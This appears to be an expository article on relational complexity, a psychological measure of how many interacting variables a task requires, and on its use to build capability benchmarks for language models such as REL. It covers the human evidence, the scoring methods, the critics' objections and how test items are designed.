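# Measuring AI model capability by the relational complexity of the tasks it solves

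## Relational complexity and the idea of a capability scale

Relational complexity (RC) measures how demanding a task is by the number of interacting variables that a person or machine must represent together to carry out its hardest step. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) proposed it as a measure of what people can process at one time, and psychologists have since used it to study reasoning, child development and brain injury. In 2026, a group at Harvard and the Broad Institute used it to build a benchmark for large language models.

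A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The score does not show what made the questions hard. A model that fails one chemistry question in five may lack the facts, or it may be unable to combine as many constraints as the harder questions require. Predicting what it will solve next depends on knowing which. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), the paper on the Harvard benchmark, argues that the usual proxies for difficulty, such as prompt length, mix such causes together. A high score may also mean only that the benchmark no longer has questions hard enough to test the model, which researchers call saturation.

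A capability scale is a single dimension on which an evaluator places tasks by their difficulty and models by what they can solve. Someone who knows a model's place on the scale could expect it to solve tasks well below that place and fail tasks well above it, including tasks nobody has tried on it. Relational complexity is one candidate for this dimension.

### Relations, arguments and binding

A relation links things of particular kinds, and its arguments are the slots those things fill. "Bigger than" has two arguments, a larger thing and a smaller one. The number of arguments is the relation's arity. A unary relation has one argument, a binary relation two, a ternary relation three and a quaternary relation four.

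Halford, Wilson and Phillips explain the idea with the example of choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money the diner has, the relation is binary, because it has two arguments, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, the relation becomes ternary. An important dinner calls for a more expensive restaurant, but importance has more influence when the diner has plenty of money than when they have little, so the diner has to consider the two together. Hunger can also tempt the diner to overspend unless money is really short. Adding it makes the relation quaternary, with money, importance, hunger and restaurant as its arguments.

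An *n*-ary relation is a subset of the Cartesian product S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ, which is the set of all the ways to pick one member from each of *n* sets. It is like a table with *n* columns, where each row is a combination that makes the relation true. The value in each column can vary, so each column adds a dimension to the space the solver has to work in.

Binding, which links a particular value to a particular argument, is harder than it sounds. Suppose John loves Mary and Tom loves Wendy. A mind that stored only the roles would know that John and Tom each love someone and that Mary and Wendy are each loved, but not who loves whom. To represent the relation, it must keep John paired with Mary and Tom with Wendy, with each person still identifiable within the pair.

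One large relation should take more capacity to process than several small ones because the number of possible rows grows exponentially with the number of arguments. If each argument can take *s* values, two separate binary relations have 2*s*² possible rows in total, while a single quaternary relation has *s*⁴. With ten values per argument, that is 200 rows against 10,000. The quaternary relation also links six pairs of arguments, while the two binary relations link only two. Halford and colleagues built this growth into a neural network model of the mind, in which a relation of arity *k* needs *n*ᵏ⁺¹ binding units if a list of *n* numbers represents each item in the relation. Their network was a hypothesis about people and works very differently from a modern language model, so the formula can't be used to predict a language model's limit.

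### Why a long task can have low complexity

Counting the peas in a box may take an hour, but the task's relational complexity is low because the person only has to add one to a running total at each step. Halford and colleagues therefore score a task by its most complex step (its peak step) and assume that the person uses the least demanding strategy available.

Counting is an example of segmentation, which means splitting a task into smaller steps and doing them one after another. Adding 79 and 86 in one's head works the same way. A person first adds 9 and 6, a ternary relation between two numbers and their sum, then remembers the partial result while adding the tens. Storing that result can be a burden of its own, but RC includes only the values that constrain the current decision.

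Some tasks resist segmentation. Halford and colleagues give the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." It has only nine words, all of them familiar, and most readers get lost in it. English offers no easy way to settle one verb at a time here, so the reader has to work out together who saw, who met and who slept, and whom the first two verbs act upon. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.)

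Planning the steps can also be harder than doing them. One example is the puzzle "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" If the days are numbered from Sunday as 1 and x is tomorrow, the puzzle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. Anyone who has learned some algebra can solve this in a few ternary steps to get x = 4, so tomorrow is Wednesday. The puzzle is frustrating when stated in days because the solver must grasp how all the pieces relate before finding a way to take them one by one. Two tasks with the same logical form can therefore make different demands, depending on the methods the solver already has.

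The other way to make a task less demanding is conceptual chunking, which means recoding several variables as one. Velocity is distance divided by time, a ternary relation, but a driver who reads 60 km/h off a dial treats it as one value and can combine it with others. The chunk hides the relation between its variables, so to work out what happens to velocity when the distance doubles and the time halves, the driver has to go back to all three. By chunking velocity, then acceleration, then force, a physics student can learn quite complex ideas without ever handling more than four variables at once. Chunks take time to learn, which is why psychologists who want to measure capacity use unfamiliar material.

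When a task exceeds capacity and neither method is available, people fall back on a simpler version of it. Halford and colleagues compare this to an experimenter who varies three factors but analyses the data two at a time, which captures most of the findings but misses the three-way interaction. A solver who simplifies a task like this will still be right much of the time, so a high average score can hide a capacity limit if few of the test's questions depend on the missing interaction.

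### The evidence for a human limit near four

In 1956, George Miller estimated that people can process about seven chunks together. Halford and colleagues reviewed later work that lowered the figure. People recalling items from memory tended to produce them in groups of about three, and a study of visual scanning found a typical value of four, with a range from three to five. Halford and colleagues argued that a chunk and a dimension are much the same, since each is an independent unit of information of any size. If so, people who can process four chunks together should be able to process at most one quaternary relation. The inference is plausible, but it rests on an analogy between chunks and dimensions, and someone could accept the limit of four chunks yet doubt that it applies to relations.

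A direct test needs problems that people can't split up or recode. Statistical interactions suit this well. In a three-way interaction, the effect of one factor depends on a second, and the size of that dependence depends on a third, so anyone who reads the factors separately will misread the result. *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford et al., 2005) reports an experiment in which people were asked to interpret such interactions from graphs.

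*What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory"?* (Raemon, 2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces part of the study's method section. Each problem paired a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic, such as cakes, with a verbal description, and participants had to select the wording that made the description true. A description might start with the preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones, and then say how that preference differs between chocolate and carrot cakes. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all with experience of reading such data, so a poor result could not simply reflect ignorance of the format.

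A graph of a four-way interaction also has more bars and text than a graph of a simpler one, and that alone might slow people down. The researchers therefore kept the amount of material about the same within each comparison and changed only the number of variables that participants had to consider together. Every variable had two levels, so one three-way interaction took eight bars, and they compared it with two two-way interactions, which took eight bars in total. They also compared one four-way interaction with two three-way ones.

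Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. On five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study. Some said that they "kept losing information". In University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a participant describes how "everything fell apart" at the four-way level. Halford and his co-authors concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

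In 1998 Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as a variable, just as the restaurant counts in the dinner example, so a three-way interaction had four dimensions, the three factors and the thing they affect. In the 2005 experiment, however, a four-way interaction was counted as four-dimensional. The height of the bars may have dropped out of the count because the descriptions were worded to make the smallest difference between bars into a single entity, such as a preference. By the older method, performance starts to decline at five variables and collapses at six. The limit is near four by either method, but the discrepancy matters to anyone who hopes to use RC as a scale, because two careful analysts could score the same task one unit apart.

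Halford and colleagues call the limit soft, meaning that it covers a range of values. They had earlier asked 30 staff and graduate students for the most complex interaction that they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. Psychologists still dispute the number. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) used five experiments to compare a four-unit model of working memory with a seven-unit model, and they say that the proper way to assess the limit is a matter of debate.

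A capability scale needs to put tasks and solvers in a sensible order, which matters more than the exact human limit. Research on children suggests that relational complexity can do this. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* gives the limit as two related entities for most two-year-olds, three for most five-year-olds and four for young adults. The number of related entities can therefore describe both what a task requires and what a person of a given age can do.

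### Carrying the idea over to language models

A language model may have no limit near four, or its limit may depend on how it works. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is an obvious way to segment a task, because the model can write down the result of one step and read it back for the next. It may therefore get through a long task without representing all of it at once. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* nevertheless reports that RC tracked the success of three leading models more closely than input size did.

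One alternative to RC is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Another is a general factor like the one found in human intelligence, known as *g*. People who do well on one ability test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the statistical dimension that accounts for these positive correlations. Researchers can look for a similar factor in models' scores.

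### Four tests of a capability scale

An evaluator should be able to score a task before running any model on it. If the evaluator calls a task complex because models fail at it, the score only restates the failures. The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone raised a version of this objection to the 1998 paper. He argued that chunking and segmentation had no explicit rules, so they could be used to explain away results that didn't fit the theory. If people solved a problem that should have been too complex for them, one could always say they had chunked it.

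Halford, Wilson and Phillips answered in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* that they had stated general principles of chunking and a procedure for finding a relation's effective complexity, which is the lowest arity it can be reduced to without losing information. They also listed effects they had predicted before anyone observed them, including in problems about balance scales. This is a fair answer for people, but it depends on a model of how the solver does the task, which the analyst has to verify independently. Psychologists have spent decades working out such models for a few well-known tasks, but nobody has done the same for most of what language models do.

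Scores should also mean the same thing in every domain, so a ternary step in chemistry should be about as demanding as a ternary step in grammar. Psychologists have applied RC to sentences, to children's mathematics and to inferences such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, so A is taller than C". Halford and colleagues report good agreement between domains, but they also say that expertise, memory and problem-solving skill affect difficulty. Difficulty also depends on operand complexity, which is how hard it is to find or compute the values that fill a relation's arguments, regardless of how many arguments there are. Comparing two numbers and comparing two molecules are both binary, but establishing what is being compared takes far more work with molecules.

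The scale should predict success beyond what simpler measures already predict. One simpler measure is the number of symbols in a problem, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips argue against it by comparing two sets of equations. The first set is x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7, x + 4 = 8 and x + 3 = 8. The second is x + 1 = 7, x + 1 = 8, x + 1 = 5 and x + 1 = 6. Every equation has five symbols, but three things vary in the first set and only two in the second, because the number added is always 1. They score the first set at three and the second at two, and think the second is probably easier, but they give no data for this pair.

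In one experiment, some young children built a tower of coloured blocks from instructions such as "red above green" and "green above blue". Others had to say in advance whether red or blue would end up higher. Building was easier, either because it is hands-on or because a child who is building can deal with one relation at a time, while a child who is predicting has to combine two. When the researchers varied the number of relations in a single decision and controlled the format, the number of relations accounted for most of the variance, and the format had no significant effect of its own.

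*Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations* (Robinson, Cocchi and colleagues, 2025) reports brain activity recorded by two methods while adults solved small puzzles resembling Sudoku. Every puzzle took a single step, which kept memory load constant while RC rose from two to four. In the networks associated with higher-order thought, RC explained the patterns common to both kinds of recording better than a measure of mental effort did. This helps to separate RC from general difficulty, at least in people, though brain patterns don't directly measure success on a task.

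Finally, the scale should forecast performance on tasks that matter outside the laboratory. Halford had such tasks in mind from the start. In University of Queensland (1998), he describes operators who have all the knowledge and skill a job requires but still fail, because they have to consider too much information at once for a single decision. After the 2005 experiment, he warned that an overloaded worker might simplify the task, overlook some factors and so make the wrong decision. The University of Queensland release gives the coordination of firefighting as an example. These were extrapolations, since the experiment tested people only on bar graphs. Evaluators of language models face a similar gap between short puzzles and the work they most want to forecast, such as a long software project or an attack on a computer network.

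## Scoring a task by its hardest step

To give a task an RC score, an analyst works out how people do it and counts the variables at the hardest step. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) summarises the rules psychologists use for this, called the Method for Analysis of Relational Complexity (MARC). The procedure below puts those rules in the order an analyst would apply them and adds a test from the 1998 paper as the third stage.

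1. Find out how people actually do the task, step by step.
2. At each step, list the variables that affect one another, so that the solver has to consider them together.
3. Check whether the relation among those variables breaks down into simpler relations without losing information.
4. Merge any variables that the solver can treat as one (conceptual chunking).
5. Take the count at the peak step as the score for the whole task.

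Andrews and colleagues applied the rules to the Tower of London puzzle, in which the player moves coloured disks between three poles, one at a time, to reach a target arrangement. At the start, a yellow disk sits on a white one on pole 1, and a blue disk on a black one on pole 3. In the easiest problem, the player moves blue to pole 2 and then puts black on top of it. Each move involves a disk and a pole, and the player can make it without thinking about the other move, so the problem is binary.

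In a harder problem, all four disks must end up on pole 3, with yellow on top and white just below it. White has to get there before yellow, but yellow is in the way, so the player must first move yellow to pole 2. This plan has four slots: white, white's destination, yellow, and yellow's temporary pole. The analysis chunks the last two together, leaving three variables, because yellow matters at this point only as an obstruction that has to go somewhere. The final move, yellow to pole 3, is binary, but the problem is scored by its hardest step, so it counts as ternary. The hardest problems have one detour nested inside another. Such a plan has six slots, which chunking reduces to four.

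The participants were 43 people who had had a stroke and 40 who had not, with an average age of 66. They earned about 96% of the available points on binary problems, 79% on ternary ones and 38% on quaternary ones, which is the order RC predicts. Simpler measures also predicted the order. The number of moves and the number of preparatory moves each helped to predict accuracy beyond what the other measures could, but RC did not. The comparison covered only 15 problems, so it is weak evidence against RC, but it shows that a correct ordering alone gives RC little support.

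### The reduction test

The third stage is the most mathematical. Simply counting a relation's arguments would often overstate its complexity, because some arguments add nothing to it. For example, if Jenny is the mother in every row of a table of mothers and children, the mother column never varies, so the relation is effectively unary. To find less obvious cases, Halford and colleagues borrow two operations from database theory. They split a table into smaller ones, then join these again and check whether this reproduces the original.

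Their example concerns who played which game where.

| Fact | Person | Game | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | tennis | school |
| 2 | John | soccer | park |
| 3 | Mark | soccer | park |
| 4 | Mark | soccer | school |

Taken alone, the first three facts form a relation that is effectively binary, even though the table has three columns. The table can be split into a list of who played what (John–tennis, John–soccer, Mark–soccer) and a list of what people played where (tennis–school, soccer–park). Matching the lists on the game joins John–tennis with tennis–school, and both soccer pairs with soccer–park. This gives back exactly the original three facts, because the game determines the place regardless of who is playing.

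The fourth fact adds soccer–school to the second list but leaves the first unchanged, because Mark–soccer is already there. When the lists are rejoined, John–soccer matches both soccer–park and soccer–school, so the new table has John playing soccer at the school, which never happened. Splitting the table by person or by place also produces false rows. Keeping all three possible lists of pairs doesn't remove the false row, because each of its pairs is in a list: John played soccer, somebody played soccer at the school, and John played something at the school. The place now depends on the person and the game together, and the relation is ternary.

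Both versions have the same columns, and the question "Who played what, and where?" would be worded the same way for either. An analyst who scored the question without looking at the facts would give one version the wrong score.

A sceptic could object that any relation becomes binary if each fact gets its own label. One could label the first event JTS, then record separately that JTS involved John, that it involved tennis and that it involved the school. Halford and colleagues answer that somebody has to combine the person, the game and the place to create the label, so the ternary step has only moved earlier. They also think it implausible that people have suitable labels ready for a task they have never seen. This answer is convincing for a person who meets the facts for the first time, but less so for a solver that has had a lot of practice with similar material.

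### Inferences, orderings and Latin squares

Someone who knows that Ann is taller than Ben, and that Ben is taller than Cara, can work out that Ann is taller than Cara. Psychologists call this a transitive inference. Although "taller than" is a binary relation, Halford and colleagues score the inference as ternary because they treat the two premises and the conclusion as the three arguments of a larger relation. For four people of different heights, there are four valid inferences of this kind.

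| First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| a > b | b > c | a > c |
| a > b | b > d | a > d |
| a > c | c > d | a > d |
| b > c | c > d | b > d |

Suppose an analyst splits this table into two lists, one pairing each first premise with its second premise and the other pairing each second premise with its conclusion. Because c > d is the second premise in two rows, rejoining the lists matches both rows' first premises with both rows' conclusions. This creates two invalid inferences, "a > c and c > d, so b > d" and "b > c and c > d, so a > d". Both conclusions are true of these four people, but they don't follow from the premises given.

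However, the test is less decisive here than in the sports example. It uses two lists at a time, and if the solver also keeps a third list pairing first premises with conclusions, both invalid rows disappear, because no row of the original pairs a > c with b > d, or b > c with a > d. Halford and colleagues themselves give "monotonically larger" (three things in descending order) as a relation that breaks down into three binary comparisons. The ternary score therefore also rests on the psychological claim that people have to consider both premises at once to work out the order.

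*Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, a 1998 reply to the metric's critics, makes the case for scoring a task by its hardest step. In a ranking of three people, "John is smarter than Stan" means that John is first or second, and "Tom is smarter than John" means that he is second or third. Only by combining the two premises can someone conclude that John is second, with Tom above him and Stan below. The reply cites a 1986 experiment that confirmed the extra load when people combine the premises.

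Ordering eight items is a ternary task, because no decision in it involves more than three items. The psychologists Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle thought the theory implied a score of eight, and argued for rejecting it because few people find the task impossible. The reply to them breaks the task into steps. Given A > C, a person can write down AC. Given A > B, the order could be ABC or ACB, and B > C then settles it as ABC. As the string grows, the task takes more steps, but each decision still involves at most three items.

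In a Latin square puzzle, each of four symbols must appear exactly once in every row and column. Andrews and colleagues asked participants to find the symbol for a single cell, working entirely in their heads. The grid below is an example that uses letters as symbols.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | A | B | *p* | *q* |
| **Row 2** | | A | D | |
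| **Row 3** | | | A | |
| **Row 4** | | | | *r* |

Finding *q* requires finding *p* first. Row 1 has A and B, which leaves C or D for *p*, and column 3 has a D, so *p* is C. This step is ternary because it combines a row with a column. Row 1 now lacks only D, so *q* is D. This second step is binary because it uses only one row. The first step is the peak step, so finding *q* is a ternary task. If the puzzle had already included the C, finding *q* would have been a binary task.

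Row 4 and column 4 are both empty, so the solver has to find *r* from the other columns. A already appears in columns 1, 2 and 3, so the A in row 4 must go in column 4, and *r* is A. This step combines information from three columns, and Andrews and colleagues score such a step as quaternary. Filling in *p*, *q* and every other cell that can be worked out from a single row and column doesn't make *r* easier to find.

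These scores count a row as a single variable even when it holds three letters, presumably because a person can scan it for the missing one. They also depend on the solver considering the three columns together. Someone with a pencil could rule out the columns one at a time (A is in column 1, so not there; A is in column 2, so not there), and each step would involve no more than a letter and a column. The quaternary score is reasonable for a person working mentally under time pressure, but it may be too high for anyone who can take notes.

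### Scoring air traffic control

Unlike in a puzzle, the analyst of a real task has to identify the variables. Air traffic control is a good place to try this because the rule for a conflict is explicit. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will be too close horizontally and vertically at the same time. In *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1*, Loft, Bolland and colleagues (2007) use limits of 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

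When one aircraft climbs through the altitude of another, the controller has to judge when the pair will lose and regain horizontal separation, and when they will lose and regain vertical separation. No single one of these four times is enough to tell whether the aircraft will be in conflict. Suppose they will be too close horizontally from minute 6 to minute 9. If they are too close vertically from minute 3 to minute 5, there is no conflict, because they regain vertical separation before minute 6. If they are too close vertically until minute 7, they are in conflict for a minute.

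Boag, Neal, Loft and Halford (2006) built a complexity score out of these moments, which they called transitions, assuming that each one is a variable the controller may have to keep in mind. Twenty-two controllers had to find and resolve conflicts in still images of air traffic. The researchers measured the controllers' speed and accuracy, and asked them to sort the images by complexity and rate their difficulty. The score explained a substantial part of the variation in perceived complexity and in response time. Performance also depended on how close the aircraft would come and how long they would stay in conflict.

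This is encouraging, since RC began in the laboratory and here it helped to predict how experts coped with material from their own job. But it doesn't show that they were combining four variables at once. Once someone has worked out the times of the four transitions, they can detect a conflict with two binary comparisons: whether the aircraft lose horizontal separation before they regain vertical separation, and whether they lose vertical separation before they regain horizontal. Much of the difficulty may lie in projecting the aircraft forward to get those times, which is operand complexity. A display with more transitions has more times to work out, so RC and operand complexity make similar predictions.

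The controllers in the 2006 study missed 10% of the conflicts although they had nothing else to do. That error rate would be alarming in a control room, but Loft and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, attribute it to the task. The instructions counted a pair of aircraft as in conflict only if it would actually break the limits, and controllers in studies of this kind mostly had to judge trajectories without their usual prediction tools. At work, controllers allow a margin because they know that wind and weight can change an aircraft's speed. An older study found that only 30% of the pairs that experts chose to separate would have come too close.

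Loft and colleagues gave prediction tools to 13 experienced controllers and seven trainees and asked whether they would intervene. Both groups always intervened when the aircraft were on course to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other. At greater distances, the experienced controllers intervened more often than the trainees. A controller who separates any pair that might come close has less need for exact times. If an analyst scored the exact calculation, the score would be correct, but for a task that controllers seldom do. The procedure therefore starts by finding out how people work.

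### What the critics disputed in 1998

John Sweller, who studies how mental load affects learning, had found that the number of interacting variables is a good measure of a task's demands. He pointed out that this number depends on what the solver has learned to chunk, and therefore on the solver's expertise. Halford and colleagues agreed, but they disputed his claim that isomorphic problems, which have the same logical structure in different words, must have the same relational complexity.

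The earlier puzzle that asks what day tomorrow is has the same structure as the equation x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, but it is much harder. According to *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, this is because the solver takes different steps. For anyone who knows some algebra, the hardest step in the equation is an ordinary subtraction, which is ternary, while the hardest step in the puzzle is the planning.

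RC therefore belongs to a process, so a problem statement has no score until someone specifies how the solver deals with it. A beginner and an expert may need different scores for the same textbook page. This defends the theory against Sweller's counterexample but makes scoring harder for the analyst. The reply gives the subtractions a score of three but doesn't score the planning, which is what makes the puzzle hard.

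Juan Pascual-Leone complained that chunking and segmentation were "theoretical loopholes." A disputed case is the proportion 4/8 = 12/24, which Halford and colleagues score as quaternary because it relates four numbers. Pascual-Leone argued that the two ratios should count as well, which makes six. Halford and colleagues replied that a ratio counts only if the solver processes it. A solver can split the task into ternary steps by working out that 4/8 is 0.5, then that 12/24 is 0.5, and seeing that the results match. But understanding why this method works, or thinking of it unaided, requires relating all four numbers, so the equation is ternary only for someone who already has the rule to follow.

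This is consistent, but it relies heavily on the analyst's judgement. The Tower of London scores have the same weakness, since chunking happens to reduce six slots to four, exactly the maximum the theory allows for a person. The rule that a chunk hides the relations inside it keeps chunking from explaining everything. An analyst who suspects chunking can therefore ask about those relations, such as how a speed changes when the distance doubles and the time halves. A quick, correct answer is evidence against the chunk, and the analyst then has to count the variables separately.

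Chalmers and McGonigle disputed the scoring of transitive inference, denying that people need to integrate the premises at all. They relied on experiments in which participants learn pairs by trial and error. The experimenter rewards choosing A over B, then B over C, and so on down to E, and afterwards offers a new pair such as B and D. Participants tend to choose B, as transitivity would predict, and so do pigeons. Picking items near one end of the series and avoiding those near the other is enough to produce this result, without considering three items together.

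The reply is that these findings are sound but concern an easier task. Models of how animals learn by association can reproduce the pigeons' choices without representing any relation between the items. Participants also do worse when they have to choose among three items, such as B, C and D, which would be odd if they had the whole order in mind. In other experiments, children do seem to build the order. Andrews and Halford showed young children pairs of coloured blocks, A above B, B above C and so on to E, and asked them to work out the order of B and D and then place C. A preference for items near one end wouldn't help a child put C between B and D. Among children who had placed B and D correctly, four-year-olds placed C correctly 42% of the time and six-year-olds 95% of the time.

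Both sides can be right about their own experiments. A transitive inference is ternary when the solver has to combine premises after seeing them once, but it may involve no relational reasoning after long training on the pairs. Anyone who sees only that a pigeon, a child or a machine chose B over D can't tell which process produced the choice.

### Scoring a solver whose method is unknown

For a language model, the analyst usually can't complete the first stage of the procedure. The 1998 definition refers to the least demanding strategy "available to humans", and Halford and colleagues warn that the best strategy for a person may not match any algorithm used in artificial intelligence. A model may have learned chunks that no person has, or lack a shortcut that schoolchildren know. A score derived from human methods is therefore a hypothesis about how demanding the task will be for the model.

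The reduction test doesn't have this problem, because it applies to the facts themselves. A short program can split and rejoin the table of games and places, and it will always classify the three-fact version as binary and the four-fact version as ternary. The program can't determine whether a particular solver uses the relation in that form or reaches the answer some other way.

Novel material makes shortcuts less likely. Halford and colleagues recommend familiar relations between unfamiliar things, such as the heights of people the solver has never heard of. The solver can't have learned their order beforehand, and the relation is easy to understand, so a failure is less likely to come from not knowing what "taller" means.

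Wrong answers can also be evidence of how a model solved the task. A solver that had kept only pairs from the four facts about John and Mark would accept the false claim that John played soccer at the school. It would reject the false claim that Mark played tennis there, because Mark never played tennis. A model that accepts the first claim much more often than the second is probably losing the three-way relation, while one that accepts both equally often more likely has a different problem.

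Two people who score the same task also need to get the same number, but published disputes show that experts sometimes don't. Chalmers and McGonigle applied the reduction test to ordering eight items and got eight, while its developers got three. For a proportion, Pascual-Leone got six and the developers got four. The arithmetic was simple in both cases, but the two sides disagreed about what the solver has to consider at one time.

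Phillips, Wilson and Halford (2009), in *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?*, acknowledge that the analysis depends on assumptions about its basic units. In transitive inference, the units are individual things, such as three people to be put in order. In class inclusion, which is the understanding that a shop has more fruit than apples, the units are sets: the fruit, the apples and the fruit that isn't apples. Both tasks score three, but Phillips and colleagues find it hard to see how the analysis of one leads naturally to that of the other. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the mappings between them, to show that the two tasks have mirror-image structures. Children master both at about the age of five, which suggests that the equal scores are right. An analyst with the scoring rules but no data on children could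 easily have chosen different units and reached a different score.

An evaluator applying RC to a language model can guard against this by writing down the assumed steps and chunks for each task before running the model, and having a second person score the tasks independently. If the two scorers disagree, the evaluator can use the written steps to find where, then rewrite the task to allow only one reading or drop it from the test.

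## Building test items that vary only in relational complexity

An evaluator needs test items that differ in the number of interacting variables and in nothing else that affects difficulty. Suppose a model is given two puzzles, one about the order of three people and one about the order of four. The second has more names, premises and text, and it takes longer to solve. If the model solves only the first, it may have reached a limit on relational complexity, but any of the other differences could also explain the failure.

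### What has to stay the same

Seven things besides relational complexity can make an item harder: the length of the input, the number of entities in it, the complexity of the operands, the number of steps, the background knowledge required, the format of the answer, and the chance of guessing correctly.

Adding entities to a test item does not necessarily add variables, though the two are easy to confuse. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes prompts that list between two and eight objects with their boxes, then ask which object goes with one of the boxes. More pairs make the prompt longer, but the answer always depends on a single pair, so RC stays the same. Length alone may have very little effect on a model's accuracy. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), three models looked up single entries in tables of up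 to 1,000 word–number pairs without a mistake, but when counting identical items in a row, the same models reached only 89, 115 and 352. Testing lookup separately, as this study did, shows whether a model can handle the length of an item before other sources of difficulty are added.

Items with few interacting variables can be padded with irrelevant ones, so that every item has the same length and number of entities. *RelPRM* (2026) does something similar with pictures. At each of three levels of task depth, its generator adds one, three or seven irrelevant objects to a scene without changing the evidence for the answer. A program then rechecks the answer, because a new object could change a comparison, for example by being the largest in the scene.

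To separate the effect of the number of steps from that of RC, a design has to vary the two independently. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave 215 students Latin square puzzles at three levels of RC, with one-step and two-step versions of each. Accuracy fell from 96% on binary puzzles to 90% on ternary and 60% on quaternary ones. The second step made students slower but had no significant effect on accuracy. A quarter of the trials used grids that looked the same but required no reasoning, so the researchers could adjust for the effort of looking at a grid and pressing a key.

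Their other experiment was less well controlled. Students put letters in order from clues such as "B < G". The ternary problems had three letters and three clues, and the quaternary problems had four of each. Because relational complexity and the amount of material increased together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

To control operand complexity, the evaluator can use the same kinds of values at every level and check that the model can handle them one at a time. When REL lengthened the numbers in one task from 10 digits to 20, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87% to 36%, although the relational complexity was the same.

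Using familiar relations between unfamiliar things also helps to control for background knowledge. *The Mental Models Training App* used a new set of two-syllable male names of similar popularity in each version of its reasoning test. Du and Sun left out letters that look like digits and used the remaining letters about equally often. For a language model, the equivalent would be names that it splits into the same number of tokens (the pieces of text it reads).

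Changing one feature at a time can still mislead if features affect one another. Cortes, Weinberger and colleagues (*What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?*, 2021) varied several features within one set of problems because earlier studies had each examined only some of them and reached different conclusions.

Items at every level should have the same answer format and number of options. The wrong options could use only words from the prompt, combined incorrectly. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026), a study of models' internal states, similarly compares words that belong to one relation with the same words in scrambled combinations.

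### REL's algebra questions

REL, a benchmark from Harvard and the Broad Institute, covers algebra, biology and chemistry. Programs generate the questions, so its developers can make new ones at a chosen level of relational complexity and know the answers in advance. Their definition of relational complexity is close to the 1998 definition but uses "independent sources of variation" instead of interacting variables.

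REL's algebra questions adapt Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a grid of figures by working out the pattern. The questions use numbers instead of figures, as in this example.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 723 | 38 | 761 |
| 152 | 204 | 356 |
| 233 | 279 | ? |

The third number in each row is the sum of the first two, so the answer is 512. The model chooses from eight options, which makes the guessing rate 12.5%. Only two of the options, 502 and 512, end in 2, so a solver could eliminate the other six by adding just the last digits, 3 and 9.

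REL has seven rules. The first four apply to an *n* × *n* grid and the other three to a stack of grids.

| Task | Rule | REL's RC |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | All the numbers in a row are the same | 1 |
| A2 | Each number is the previous one plus a fixed amount | 2 |
| A3 | Every row has the same *n* numbers in a different order | *n* |
| A4 | The last number is the sum of the others in its row, some with a minus sign | *n* |
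| A5 | Each number is the sum of four earlier ones in fixed positions | 4 |
| A6 | Each number is the sum of five earlier ones in fixed positions | 5 |
| A7 | Each number is the sum of its neighbours, modulo 7 | 6 |

For most of the rules, the generator picks some starting numbers at random, uses the rule to fill in the rest and hides one of them. It made 125 questions for each rule at each of four sizes, 3,500 in all.

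### Evolutionary trees and molecules

The main biology task, B1, concerns homoplasy, in which distantly related organisms share a feature that they did not inherit from a common ancestor. The model receives DNA sequences and a family tree, and must list the taxa (species or other groups) that show homoplasy. To make a question, the generator draws a random tree, simulates a DNA sequence for each taxon, picks some taxa that are not too close on the tree, and copies a short stretch of DNA (a motif) into all of them. RC is the number of taxa that share the motif.

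The standard question has 50 taxa, sequences of 1,000 letters, a motif of 50 letters and two taxa that share it. The developers changed one of these numbers at a time, which gave 2,600 questions. This is a good control because raising the number of taxa that share the motif from two to 25 leaves the amount of DNA and the size of the tree unchanged.

As RC rises, however, the answer also gets longer, and the model scores only if it lists exactly the right taxa. Suppose a model considers each sharing taxon separately and recognises it 90% of the time. Even if it never adds a wrong one, it will get the whole list right with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, when there are four taxa, and 0.9²⁵, or 7%, when there are 25. Its score would fall sharply as RC rose, even though it never had to consider two taxa together. Scoring each taxon separately would show whether this is happening.

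The three main chemistry tasks give molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text. In C1, the correct answer is "yes" if all the molecules in a set have the same formula, as in one example where all five have three carbon, three hydrogen and three chlorine atoms. To make a "no" question, the generator replaces one molecule with one that has a different formula. There are 1,000 questions, 100 for each of ten set sizes from five to 50 molecules. GPT-5.2 scored 50%, the same as guessing, according to the project page by Fesser, Ektefaie and colleagues, *Exploring relational reasoning capabilities in LLMs with REL*.

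In C2, a model must find the largest connected piece that a set of drug molecules have in common. Its 1,016 questions use only sets that share a piece of at least eight atoms. REL gives both C1 and C2 an RC of two and attributes the greater difficulty of C2 to operand complexity, since finding a shared structure is harder than counting atoms.

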